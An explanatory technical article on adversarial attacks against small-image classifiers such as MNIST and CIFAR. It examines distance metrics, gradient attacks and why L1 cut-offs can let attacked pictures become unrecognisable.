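# Distance thresholds for adversarial examples on small images: unrecognisable pictures and the choice of L1 cut-offs

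## Small images, attacks on classifiers, and how distance is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed or built to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. With images, the usual method is to take a picture that the classifier labels correctly and change its pixel values slightly until the label changes. Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, each with co-authors, described the effect in 2013, and many papers on attacks and defences followed.

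An adversarial attack may change a picture only slightly, because an attacker with no limit could paste in a different picture, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remark in *Position* that swapping a cat for a dog is not an interesting attack, which is why the field limited the distance between the attacked image and the original, as a proxy for visual similarity. The choice of limit is a matter of judgement. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), for example, set it at a summed pixel change of 60. The difficulty of choosing a limit is easiest to see on very small images, which researchers have also attacked most.

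### MNIST and CIFAR

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. Each digit is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers from 0 (background) to 255 (ink). LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits, and that each one fits a box of 20 by 20 pixels inside the larger frame. At least 384 of the 784 pixels are therefore background, and an attacker can only increase their values.

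CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures at the same size, in 100 classes. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes how each picture is stored as 3,072 numbers, with 1,024 red values followed by 1,024 green and 1,024 blue. Attacks alter these numbers, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1.

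Small images take less computing power to work with. *ATRAS* (2021), a study that trained networks to resist a single fast attack, left out ImageNet, the standard collection of larger photographs, because the study's many repeated runs took too much computation. *Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) chose MNIST and CIFAR-10 also because they make comparison with other methods easy and give the attack a smaller space to search. Habit then reinforced the choice. According to *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, trying every new attack on the same couple of published MNIST and CIFAR-10 models had become common practice, to the point where some attacks may have overfitted to them.

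Researchers also have scientific reasons for using these small-image datasets, and the reasons differ between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone could train strongly resistant models, and therefore the only one on which to study those models' errors. CIFAR-10 stays in use because nobody has solved the problem of resisting attacks on it. Rando and colleagues call resistance to small pixel changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

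### How a gradient attack works

A classifier turns an image into a probability for each class. The loss is a single number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label. It is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and it rises as that probability falls. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image's pixels.

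1. Compute the loss for the current image, then its gradient. The gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. Backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses, produces the whole list in one pass.
2. Take a small step: nudge each value up if its entry is positive and down if it is negative.
3. Clip. Any value above 1 goes back to 1 and any value below 0 goes back to 0. If the attack has a distance limit, pull the image back inside that too.
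4. Repeat from the new image until the classifier errs or the steps run out.

Suppose the limit is a change of 0.3 per pixel and each step is 0.05. A pixel at 0.98 with a positive gradient moves to 1.03 and comes back to 1. A pixel at 0.40 with a negative gradient can fall for six steps, to 0.10, and then has to stop. In symbols, with α for the step size and y for the correct label:

x_new = clip( x_old + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x_old, for label y) )

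*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this loop, known as projected gradient descent, the standard test of a defence. It builds on the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which takes a single step of the full permitted size. That step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

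The sign rule suits a distance that limits the change to each pixel separately. It suits the L1 distance much less well, because L1 limits the sum of all the changes, and the most efficient step then puts the whole change into the pixel with the largest gradient. That pixel soon reaches 0 or 1, however, and the rest of the change has to go to the pixel with the next largest gradient. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that earlier L1 attacks had handled this badly. They pulled the image back to the L1 limit first and then clipped it to the valid range, which often left it closer to the original than the limit required and put part of the permitted region out of reach. As a result, some defences had looked more robust than they were.

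The loop above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, such as "truck" for a picture of a frog, and takes steps that lower the loss for "truck". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran targeted attacks in three ways: picking the target at random, trying every wrong class and reporting the easiest, and trying every wrong class and reporting the hardest. Requiring a particular class can increase the distance to the nearest successful image but never reduce it, because any image of the frog that is classified as a truck would also count as a success in an untargeted attack.

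Attacks also differ in what they do with distance. A fixed-budget attack never leaves a given distance from the original and looks for the worst error inside it. A minimum-distance attack looks for the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong, wherever that may be. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, describe the two families as two ways of settling one trade-off, since a more confident error generally costs a larger change. Szegedy's original method belongs to the minimum-distance family. It minimises

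c · (L2 distance)² + loss for the target class

and repeats the search with different values of the constant c until it has found the closest image that works.

Unlike a fixed-budget attack, a minimum-distance attack has no built-in cut-off. It returns an image at whatever distance was needed to fool the classifier, and the evaluator must decide afterwards whether that image counts. *σ-zero* (2024) introduces a minimum-distance attack and compares it with fixed-budget attacks by discarding every result beyond the budget.

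### Four ways to measure a change

Write x for the original image, x′ for the attacked one, and δ for the perturbation x′ − x, so that δᵢ is the change to the i-th value. Most distances in this literature come from one formula, the Lp norm:

Lp = ( |δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 or 2 in the formula gives L1 and L2, and L-infinity is the limit as p goes to infinity. L0 is named like the others but is just a count of the changed values. If an attack changes a four-pixel image from 0.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the perturbation is +0.6, −0.3, +0.2 and 0.

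- L0, the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0, is 3.
- L1, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.1.
- L2, the square root of the summed squares, is √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0) = √0.49 = 0.7.
- L-infinity, the largest single absolute change, is 0.6.

One perturbation thus has four sizes, so a threshold is meaningful only when the distance is specified. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein use a threshold of 12 for L1 and give 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 (about 0.03) for L-infinity as the standard thresholds.

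Distances are easy to confuse because they can depend on the pixel scale and on how a paper counts colour changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the same toy perturbation has an L1 distance of 280.5 and an L-infinity distance of 153, while L0 is still 3. Carlini and Wagner use the 0 to 1 scale, as does most later work. Carlini and Wagner also count a colour pixel once in L0 even if its red, green and blue values all change. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, count the values separately, up to a maximum of 3,072 for a CIFAR picture. An attack that recolours a single pixel can therefore have an L0 distance of 1 in one paper and 3 in another.

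None of these numbers comes from a theory of vision. Carlini and Wagner said that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly, and they left the search for a better one to others.

### The usual definition and what it takes for granted

Let f be the classifier, y the correct class of x, D one of the distances above and ε (epsilon) the cut-off. Sharif and colleagues state the standard definition as three conditions, all of which x′ must meet to count as an adversarial example:

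- f(x) = y: the classifier is right on the original.
- f(x′) ≠ y: it is wrong on the changed image.
- D(x, x′) ≤ ε: the changed image lies within the cut-off.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that some papers drop the first condition and accept any x′ that the classifier labels differently from x. The distance condition has lasted better. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still sets up the problem as a search inside an Lp ball, the set of all images within ε of the original.

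No human viewer appears anywhere in these conditions. This is deliberate. The true label of a picture depends on human perception, and Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, point out that human perception is hard to model or test, so researchers limit the amount of change instead. The substitution works only if every image within ε of x still belongs to class y. Carlini and colleagues state this as the assumption that motivates the definition. Tramèr and colleagues write it as an equation, O(x′) = O(x), where O is an imaginary oracle that returns the label people would give, or a "garbage class" if people cannot label the image at all. (They also give a broader definition, with no distance in it, under which x′ is adversarial whenever f(x′) differs from O(x′).)

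If an image within the cut-off no longer fits its original label, the scoring wrongly favours either the attack or the classifier. An attack may be counted as successful when the picture has become unrecognisable and no answer would be correct, or when a 3 has become a 5 and the classifier correctly answers "5". A classifier that still calls that picture a 3 is credited with robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates, from a small study with human viewers, that the original label no longer suits roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

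It helps to keep four outcomes apart, because papers often run them together.

A changed image is *imperceptible* if people cannot tell it from the original. Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change that nobody could see. An image is *label-preserving* if people still give it the original class, whether or not they notice the change, as when they can still see a frog under coloured speckle. It is *unrecognisable* if people see no class in it, as with a CIFAR picture in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that was an L1 distance of 1,000 from the original. It is *class-changed* if people see a different class, as when Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. Unrecognisable and class-changed images are both *invalid* because the original label no longer fits.

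A cut-off that guarantees a change is imperceptible can be far stricter than one that guarantees the image keeps its label. The two criteria are easily confused. For example, Sharif and colleagues describe the goal of most attacks as imperceptibility, but their experiment asks separate groups of people to name what the original and changed images show, then compares the answers. This tests whether the label survives, and the answers could match even if people clearly saw the damage.

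### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attack can change each image by up to a stated distance, ε. The measured value is an upper bound, as *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) makes explicit, because a stronger attack might find errors that a weaker one missed. Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy as a curve, which equals ordinary accuracy at a distance of zero and falls as the permitted distance grows. A single reported figure is the value of that curve at one chosen ε.

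Adversarial training has held up better than other defences. At each training step, the developer attacks the current batch of images, then trains the network to give the attacked versions their original labels. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the weights that minimise the average loss when the attacker picks, for each image, the perturbation within ε that maximises the loss. Their models kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. Results on CIFAR-10 have improved slowly since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists models for the L-infinity limit of 8/255, and the most robust of them labels 93.6% of untouched test images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones.

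The training procedure relies on the same assumption as the definition. It rewards the network for giving the original label to every image within ε, including any that people would label differently.

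## How an attack can end in an unrecognisable picture

Most attacked images look almost the same as the originals. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, however, the attack often produced a wrong label only by making the picture unrecognisable. The paper is mainly about malware detectors, and its defence for image classifiers is a side experiment. The damage appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which led the researchers to introduce their cut-off of 60. They attributed it to the small size of the images, but the details of the experiment point to other causes: a search with no outer limit, an unusual network, a requirement that errors be confident, and a fairly weak attack.

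### Weights that can only add

The researchers designed the defence to decide whether a file is malware. A list of features x represents the file, with each feature set to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results, adds a fixed bias b, and labels the file malware if the total is zero or more. Ordinary training gives negative weights to features typical of harmless files, so a malware author can evade detection by appending harmless-looking content until the total drops below zero.

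The defence rules out negative weights by resetting them to zero after each training step. The weighted sum w·x can then never fall below zero, so b has to be negative if the classifier is ever to answer "harmless". The rule becomes:

"malware" if w·x ≥ |b|, otherwise "harmless"

Adding features can only raise w·x, so to get past the detector, the author has to remove features that have nonzero weight. That may stop the program from working.

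The same reasoning holds for a neural network if the last layer has no negative weights and receives no negative inputs. The common ReLU activation ensures the second condition by replacing negative values with zero. The paper illustrates this with LeNet, a small image network, and two MNIST classes, "1" (positive) and "0" (negative). The attack alters a handwritten 1 to try to make the network classify it as "0". On the ordinary network, the attack adds ink in a ring, roughly where a 0 would have it, while on the constrained network it has to remove ink from the stroke of the 1, and the result no longer looks like a realistic digit.

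### From two classes to ten

With more than two classes, the constraint is not enough. Most classifiers turn their raw scores v into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the probability exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ). An attacker can get the label they want by raising its score and leaving the others alone. The paper's example is a cat that the attacker wants labelled "potato". Suppose the scores are 5 for "cat" and 0 for "potato", ignoring all other classes. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%. If the attacker raises the "potato" score to 10, "potato" gets 99.3%, although the score for "cat" is still 5.

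The defence therefore replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, σ(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)), which turns the raw score into a number between 0 and 1. Each output is then divided by the sum of the outputs to give the final probabilities. If the raw score for "cat" stays at 5, its output is 0.993. The output for "potato" cannot exceed 1, so its probability is at most 1 / 1.993, or about 50%. To reach 99%, the attacker has to reduce the "cat" output to about 0.01, which means lowering its raw score from 5 to about −4.6.

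In an ordinary final layer, features typical of potatoes can have negative weights for "cat", so adding potato features also lowers the cat score. The non-negative layer prevents this, so the cat score falls only if the cat features weaken. The two halves of the defence depend on each other. Earlier work had proved that a non-negative network with softmax is equivalent to some unconstrained network, so there was little reason to expect the constraint to help by itself.

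The image version has a gap, though. The researchers first trained each network in the usual way, then retrained it with the constraint on the final fully connected layers only. The earlier layers, which turn pixels into features, kept their negative weights. An attacker can therefore weaken a "cat" feature by adding a pattern that the earlier layers weigh against it, without erasing the ears or whiskers.

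### A search with no outer limit

The attack was an iterated gradient attack, a version of the loop described in the previous section, and the researchers ran it with Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, explain that they built the library around minimum-distance attacks, which adjust their own settings to find the smallest perturbation that works. The manual page Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, which covers the library's first major version, gives the default procedure for the iterated attacks:

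1. Take the smallest of 100 step sizes between 0 and 1, where 1 is the full range of a pixel value.
2. Run ten gradient steps of that size.
3. If the image still does not meet the attacker's goal, move on to the next larger step size.

If the step sizes are evenly spaced, the smallest is 0.01. In the version of the attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, one step of this size can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR picture by 0.01, which gives an L1 distance of up to 30.7. Two such steps in the same direction can exceed 60. A single step of the largest size, 1, sends every value that has a non-zero gradient to 0 or 1, whatever it was before. Even an attacker who can change each pixel by only up to 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey.

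Foolbox had a "threshold" setting, but its default was None. Even when set, it did not cap the distance. According to Foolbox's manual page for the class that stores the results, the threshold only stops the search early once the perturbation is small enough, and the returned image may lie beyond it. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* reports using "Foolbox's default threshold" for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 photographs. It does not give the library version, but if the default was None, its attacks on Tiny ImageNet had no distance limit.

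The default distance in these attacks was also the mean squared change. Unless the researchers altered that setting, the search favoured images with a small mean squared change, and they used the L1 distance only to judge the results.

The library's developers soon recommended the Basic Iterative Method over the two older iterated attacks, in the release notes for version 1.2.0, reproduced on Safety's *Foolbox* page. By default, the method runs a binary search over the size of the permitted change and the step size together. One variant minimises the L1 distance directly.

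The paper's pictures show how far the older kind of search could move from the original image. A truck at an L1 distance of 10 is still clearly a truck. A deer at some larger distance keeps its colours, but the researchers could not say what label it should have. At 400 the original object is gone, and at 1,000 nothing of the original picture is left.

The lack of a distance limit made these results possible, but it cannot have caused them alone. A search without a limit still stops near the original if it finds an image there that meets the attacker's goal. It reaches a distance of 400 only if no closer image meets that goal, or if the search misses the closer images that do.

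### The demand for confident errors

In these experiments, the attacker had to make the network assign the image to a chosen wrong class with at least a given probability p. The researchers cared most about p of 90% and above. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they tried every other class as the target, including those least like the original. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet they picked one target at random.

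A more confident error generally requires a larger change to the image, and with sigmoid outputs the required change grows steeply. In the two-class example above, the attacker can reach 50% confidence in the wrong class without changing the "cat" output. To reach 90%, the attacker has to lower that output from 0.993 to 0.11, and to reach 99%, to 0.01.

The researchers found the non-negative networks easier to fool than ordinary ones when a low-confidence error counted as success. They suggest that the attack pushes the class probabilities towards being equal. With ten classes, each is then about 10%, so a slight lead decides the network's answer. Turning that lead into a confident answer is harder, and an attack with no limit can keep changing the picture to get there.

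The effect of requiring high confidence therefore depends on the defence. An attacker can raise an ordinary softmax network's confidence by adding evidence for the new class, but on the non-negative network the attacker must also remove evidence for the old one. The paper's appendix supports this reading, because it links the large distances on CIFAR specifically to attacks on the non-negative networks.

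### Errors that a weak attack misses

A minimum-distance attack returns the nearest error it has found, which may be much farther from the original picture than the nearest error that exists. When it performs badly, it can therefore return a picture damaged more than necessary, whereas a fixed-budget attack that performs badly reports no error. Finding the true minimum is close to impossible in practice, so Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation.

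*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows the size of this effect by comparing its own attack, FAB, with several others on the same models. FAB treats the classifier as linear around the current image to estimate the nearest class boundary. It then computes two points on that estimated boundary, the one nearest to the current image and the one nearest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two, which keeps it from drifting away from the original. Whenever it finds a misclassified image, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

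The main competing attack for L1 was EAD, the elastic-net attack, which minimises a mixture of L1 and squared L2 distance. The table gives the mean L1 distance of the errors each attack found.

| Model | EAD | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 6.38 | 6.04 |
| MNIST, trained against L-infinity attacks | 8.26 | 3.36 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 attacks | 12.18 | 12.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3.01 | 2.87 |
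| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 5.79 | 6.03 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 7.94 | 8.05 |

The two attacks give nearly the same results on five of the six models, and EAD does slightly better on both adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. On the MNIST model trained against L-infinity attacks, EAD's images are on average almost two and a half times as far from the originals as FAB's. Someone who had run only EAD would have concluded that this model needs larger L1 changes than the ordinary one, but FAB's results show the opposite.

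Much of FAB's lead there comes from running it from several starting points. At an L1 distance of 5, the model still classified 76.0% of images correctly under EAD and 78.3% under FAB with a single start. Under FAB, this fell to 39.4% with ten starts and 17.6% with 100. SparseFool, another attack meant for L1, barely worked. Even at a distance of 12.5, the model's accuracy was 96.4% under SparseFool, compared with 0.5% under FAB. The spread is as wide for L2. On the same model, the mean L2 distance was 4.95 with DeepFool, an attack designed for speed, and 1.12 with FAB.

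Croce and Hein attribute such failures to gradient masking, in which the model misclassifies some nearby images but its gradient gives the attacker no usable direction towards them. Their clearest example is a CIFAR-10 model that appeared to keep 90.2% accuracy under projected gradient descent at the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. Its raw scores were so large that the gradient of the loss rounded to zero. Dividing the scores by a million, which changes none of the model's predictions, cut the accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size cut it to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any adjustment.

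Something similar may have happened with the non-negative networks. In the malware part of the paper, the attack failed on 4.6% of files because the sigmoid output had rounded to exactly 1.0 and left no gradient to follow. The image networks also end in sigmoids, although the paper does not report the same fault there. The researchers tested for masking in another way, by making adversarial images for the unconstrained network and feeding them to the constrained one. Only 1.042% fooled it, which is some evidence against masking, but images made for one network can fail on another for many reasons. The researchers also acknowledge that projected gradient descent and the Carlini and Wagner attack defeat the image defence, even with a chosen target class. This is more important evidence, because if stronger attacks succeed where the iterated gradient attack fails, at least part of the apparent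 resistance was due to the weakness of that attack.

The paper gives no distances for the stronger attacks, so it is unclear how much of the damage to the pictures is due to the defence. Running a minimum-distance attack such as FAB on the non-negative networks, with the same target confidence, would help to settle this. If the attack found confident errors at an L1 distance of 10, the pictures at 400 would mostly be the result of a poor search. If it also needed distances in the hundreds, the defence would indeed be forcing the attacker to make the image unrecognisable.

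### How far small image size explains the damage

Croce and Hein's measurements make the paper's explanation, that the pictures were small, hard to accept as the main cause. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 32 by 32 photographs after a mean L1 change of about 3, a twentieth of the cut-off, and even the adversarially trained models misclassify them after about 6 to 8. Croce and Hein did not require a confident error or a particular wrong class, but their images were just as small.

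The evidence for the explanation is that the researchers did not see ruined images on Tiny ImageNet, but that experiment differed in more than image size. It used a larger network with layers already trained on ImageNet, 200 classes instead of ten, and a model that labelled only 56.3% of clean images correctly, so many images were already easy to push into another class. The attack also rarely succeeded against the non-negative version, so there were fewer ruined images to notice. The random choice of target class cannot explain the difference, because CIFAR-100 had that too and its images were still ruined.

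There is a theoretical case for an effect of size, and a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Let m be the lead of the correct class over another class in raw score, and g the gradient of that lead with respect to the pixel values. If the network is roughly linear near the image, and if the limits of the pixel range do not get in the way, the distance to the nearest error is

distance in Lp ≈ m / ‖g‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

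For L-infinity, the divisor is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For L2 it is the gradient's Euclidean length, and for L1 it is the largest absolute entry.

Copying each pixel into a block of four doubles the picture's resolution. If the network then averages each block, every gradient entry falls to a quarter of its size, and there are four times as many entries. When a perturbation is copied in the same way, its L-infinity distance stays the same, its L2 distance doubles and its L1 distance quadruples. An L1 distance of 60 on the small picture becomes 240 on the large one, but the perturbation looks exactly the same, so the extra pixels, which carry no new information, don't protect the picture from damage.

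The result is different if each new pixel adds a little evidence of its own. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses an artificial task of this kind. One feature agrees with the label, say, 95% of the time. Each of d other features leans towards the label by a small amount η, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging these d weak features gives more than 99% accuracy when η is at least 3/√d. An attacker can reverse the lean of every weak feature by shifting each one by 2η.

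With η at 3/√d, an attack must shift each feature by 0.108 when there are 3,072 weak features, the number of values in a CIFAR picture, but by only 0.054 when there are 12,288, the number in a 64 by 64 colour picture. The change per value halves, while the L1 distance doubles from about 333 to 665. In this model, a fainter change could make a classifier fail on larger images. This assumes that each feature gets weaker as the number of features grows. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly copies of each other, so real pictures lie somewhere between the two calculations.

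Other differences between datasets can easily outweigh the effect of image size. MNIST digits have about a quarter as many values as CIFAR pictures, so by the second calculation they should need roughly twice the change per pixel. But Croce and Hein's mean L-infinity distances for the ordinary models are 0.066 on MNIST and 0.006 on CIFAR-10, a factor of eleven. Bold strokes on an empty background are much harder to confuse than small photographs, and the two models also have different designs.

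A frog that covers a few hundred pixels has little detail to lose, so speckle could hide it more easily than it would hide a frog in a larger photograph. The images' small size could therefore explain why the damaged pictures were unrecognisable, but not why the attack moved so far from the originals.

### Noise and changed classes

A large perturbation does not always leave a ruin. On adversarially trained models, it can produce a picture of something else.

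Tsipras and colleagues explain why adversarially trained models behave differently from ordinary ones. A model that must keep its answer under every small change in a permitted set cannot depend on faint patterns that those changes can overwrite. In the paper's artificial task, adversarial training makes the classifier stop using the many weak features and rely on the one strong feature. In real images, the features that survive this training tend to be ones that people also see. Tsipras and colleagues also found that the features of adversarially trained models give clean interpolations between classes, similar to those of generative adversarial networks, which are built to produce realistic images. An attack that follows the gradient of such a model for long enough can therefore draw in the shape of the target class, whereas the same attack on an ordinary model would be more likely to add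 speckle.

Even on adversarially trained models, a large distance can result from an attack that searches poorly. The developers of the MNIST model trained against L-infinity changes of 0.3 also tested it with L2 attacks, using projected gradient descent. The model kept fairly good accuracy at an L2 distance of 4.5, where they observed that the changes were large enough to confuse even a person. On the public version of that model, Croce and Hein found that a single run of projected gradient descent left 59.8% accuracy at an L2 distance of 3, whereas FAB with ten starts reduced it to zero at 2.5. The confusing pictures at 4.5 were therefore much farther from the originals than they needed to be.

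A small change can also alter an image's class. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. The L1 distance was therefore at most 20, a third of the cut-off that *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* applied to MNIST.

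## What an L1 distance amounts to in pixels

An L1 distance is the total absolute change across all the values in an image. It does not show how many values changed or how much each one changed, so perturbations that look nothing alike can all have an L1 distance of 60.

### Spreading or concentrating the change

A CIFAR picture has 3,072 values. If an attack changes them all equally, a distance of 60 changes each value by 60 / 3,072 ≈ 0.0195, or about 5/255. The attack can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. Turning one pixel from black to white adds 3 to the distance, because its red, green and blue values each go from 0 to 1. A distance of 60 is therefore enough to turn 20 of the picture's 1,024 pixels from black to white and leave the other 98% unchanged.

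The table shows both extremes for the cut-off and for three distances from *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, which describes the truck as clear at the first, the object as lost at the second and the picture as destroyed at the third.

| L1 distance on CIFAR | Change per value if spread evenly | Pixels turned from black to white if concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8/255 | 3 |
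| 60 | 5/255 | 20 |
| 400 | 33/255 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 83/255 | 333 |

A distance of 10, spread evenly over all the values in a picture, changes each one by less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Two unrelated pictures whose values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 differ by a third per value on average, which makes the distance between them about 1,024. An attack that moves such a picture by 1,000 therefore changes it about as much as replacing it with another such picture would. A distance of 400 is enough to turn a low-contrast picture, with values on average 0.13 away from mid-grey, into a plain grey square.

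An MNIST digit has 784 values, so an L1 distance of 60 spread evenly changes each value by about 19.5/255, four times as much as on CIFAR. The same distance can instead turn 60 pixels from black to white. For comparison, code in the forum thread *MNIST mean and std* computes the average pixel value of the training set as 0.1307, and Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Evaluate Pixel Scaling Methods for Image Classification* reports the same average as 33.3 on the scale from 0 to 255. An average digit therefore contains 784 × 0.1307 ≈ 102 units of ink, where one unit is one fully white pixel.

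A distance of 60 could erase almost three fifths of that ink or move about 30 units of it, since moved ink counts both where it disappears and where it reappears. Turning a 3 into a 5 took at most 20.

### What an L1 distance implies about L2 and L-infinity

For any perturbation of n values, the distances obey

L-infinity ≤ L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √n · L2 ≤ n · L-infinity

The first three are equal when only one value changes, and the last three are equal when every value changes by the same amount. The pixel range adds a tighter limit. Each squared change is at most the change itself times the largest change, so

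L2² ≤ L1 · L-infinity ≤ L1

where the last step holds because no value can move by more than 1. An L1 distance of 60 on CIFAR is therefore compatible with any L2 distance from 60/√3,072 ≈ 1.08 to √60 ≈ 7.75, and with a largest single change anywhere from 5/255 to the full range.

The usual L-infinity limit on CIFAR allows every value to change by 8/255, which gives an L1 distance of 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96. An attack that changes more than 62% of the values by the full 8/255 exceeds the L1 cut-off of 60. A picture can therefore count as a success in an L-infinity evaluation but as a failure under the L1 cut-off. The gap is larger on MNIST, where the L-infinity limit of 0.3 allows an L1 distance of 235, more than twice the ink in an average digit. But the usual L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR allows an L1 distance of at most 27.7.

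The inequalities also limit how concentrated the change can be, because at least L1² / L2² values must have changed. At an L1 distance of 60, an L2 distance of 1.08 means that every value changed, while an L2 distance of 4 means that at least 225 did.

### How the pixel range cuts into the L1 ball

The points within an L1 distance of 60 of an image form a ball with flat faces and sharp corners. At each corner, a single pixel value has changed by 60. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so no image can lie at a corner, and an attacker can only reach the part of the ball that remains when all the corners are cut off.

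Croce and Hein showed that, when the loss is roughly linear near the image, the best single step pushes values to 0 or 1 in order of gradient magnitude until the permitted distance is used up. Suppose the permitted distance is 2 and the three largest gradient entries are +0.9, −0.8 and +0.5, for values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. The attack raises the first value by 0.7 to 1 and lowers the second by 0.6 to 0. The remaining 0.7 raises the third value to 0.9. The expected rise in the loss is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.46. An attack that ignored the pixel range would put the whole 2 into the first value, but clipping would reduce that change to 0.7 and the expected rise in the loss to 0.63.

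Because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the best perturbation is spread over more values. If pixel values are distributed uniformly over that range, each has half the range left to move on average, so each unit of L1 distance changes about two values. Croce and Hein calculate that the best step at a distance of 12 changes 24.7 values on average. The same reasoning gives about 121 changed values at a distance of 60, or 4% of the values in a CIFAR picture, and an L2 distance of about 6.3. If each change falls on a different pixel, up to 12% of the pixels have a strongly altered colour.

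The number of values that change also depends on the picture. In a uniformly mid-grey picture, no value can move by more than 0.5, so a distance of 60 requires changing at least 120 values. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so in a given direction each can move across almost the whole range or hardly at all. The best step skips the pixels with no room to move and therefore changes little more than 60 pixels, nearly all of them completely.

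A real attack takes many steps, and it would progress slowly if it changed so few values at a time. Croce and Hein's attack starts by changing a fifth of all values at once, then gradually changes fewer. In the final iterations, the number of values it changes is typically back to around twice the permitted distance.

### One perturbation in different units

Papers do not always report L1 distance as a sum on the 0 to 1 scale. The table lists the values other conventions give for a CIFAR perturbation whose L1 distance is 60.

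| Unit | Reading |
|---|---|
| Sum, values from 0 to 1 | 60 |
| Sum, values from −1 to 1 | 120 |
| Sum, values from 0 to 255 | 15,300 |
| Mean per value, from 0 to 1 | 0.0195 |
| Mean per pixel, with the three colours added together | 0.0586 |

The pixel scale often depends on the network. In *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021), which attacked several ImageNet classifiers, the allowed range was 2 units wide for one network and 255 for two others. The attacks whose images most often fooled other networks came close to those maximums, and many of the images were nothing but noise. A reading near 2 on one network thus meant the same kind of ruin as a reading near 255 on another. (It also shows that ruined images are not confined to thumbnails.)

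Many MNIST programs subtract the mean, 0.1307, from every pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, 0.3081. The subtraction cancels out when one image is compared with another, but the division turns a distance of 60 into about 195.

Even specialists mix up units and thresholds. Croce and Hein found that one paper gave its L1 threshold as 2000/255, or 7.8, although its authors confirmed that the reported robust accuracy of 55.0% was for a threshold of 12. The threshold made a considerable difference in Croce and Hein's own tests, where the same model kept 60.6% accuracy at a distance of 8 and 51.9% at 12.

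Averaging over pixels can make a large change sound small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) divides the L1 distance by the number of values and reports the result as a percentage. Its search always fooled the MNIST networks with a change of less than 7%. For an image with 784 values, 7% is an L1 distance of about 55, which is more than half the ink in an average digit.

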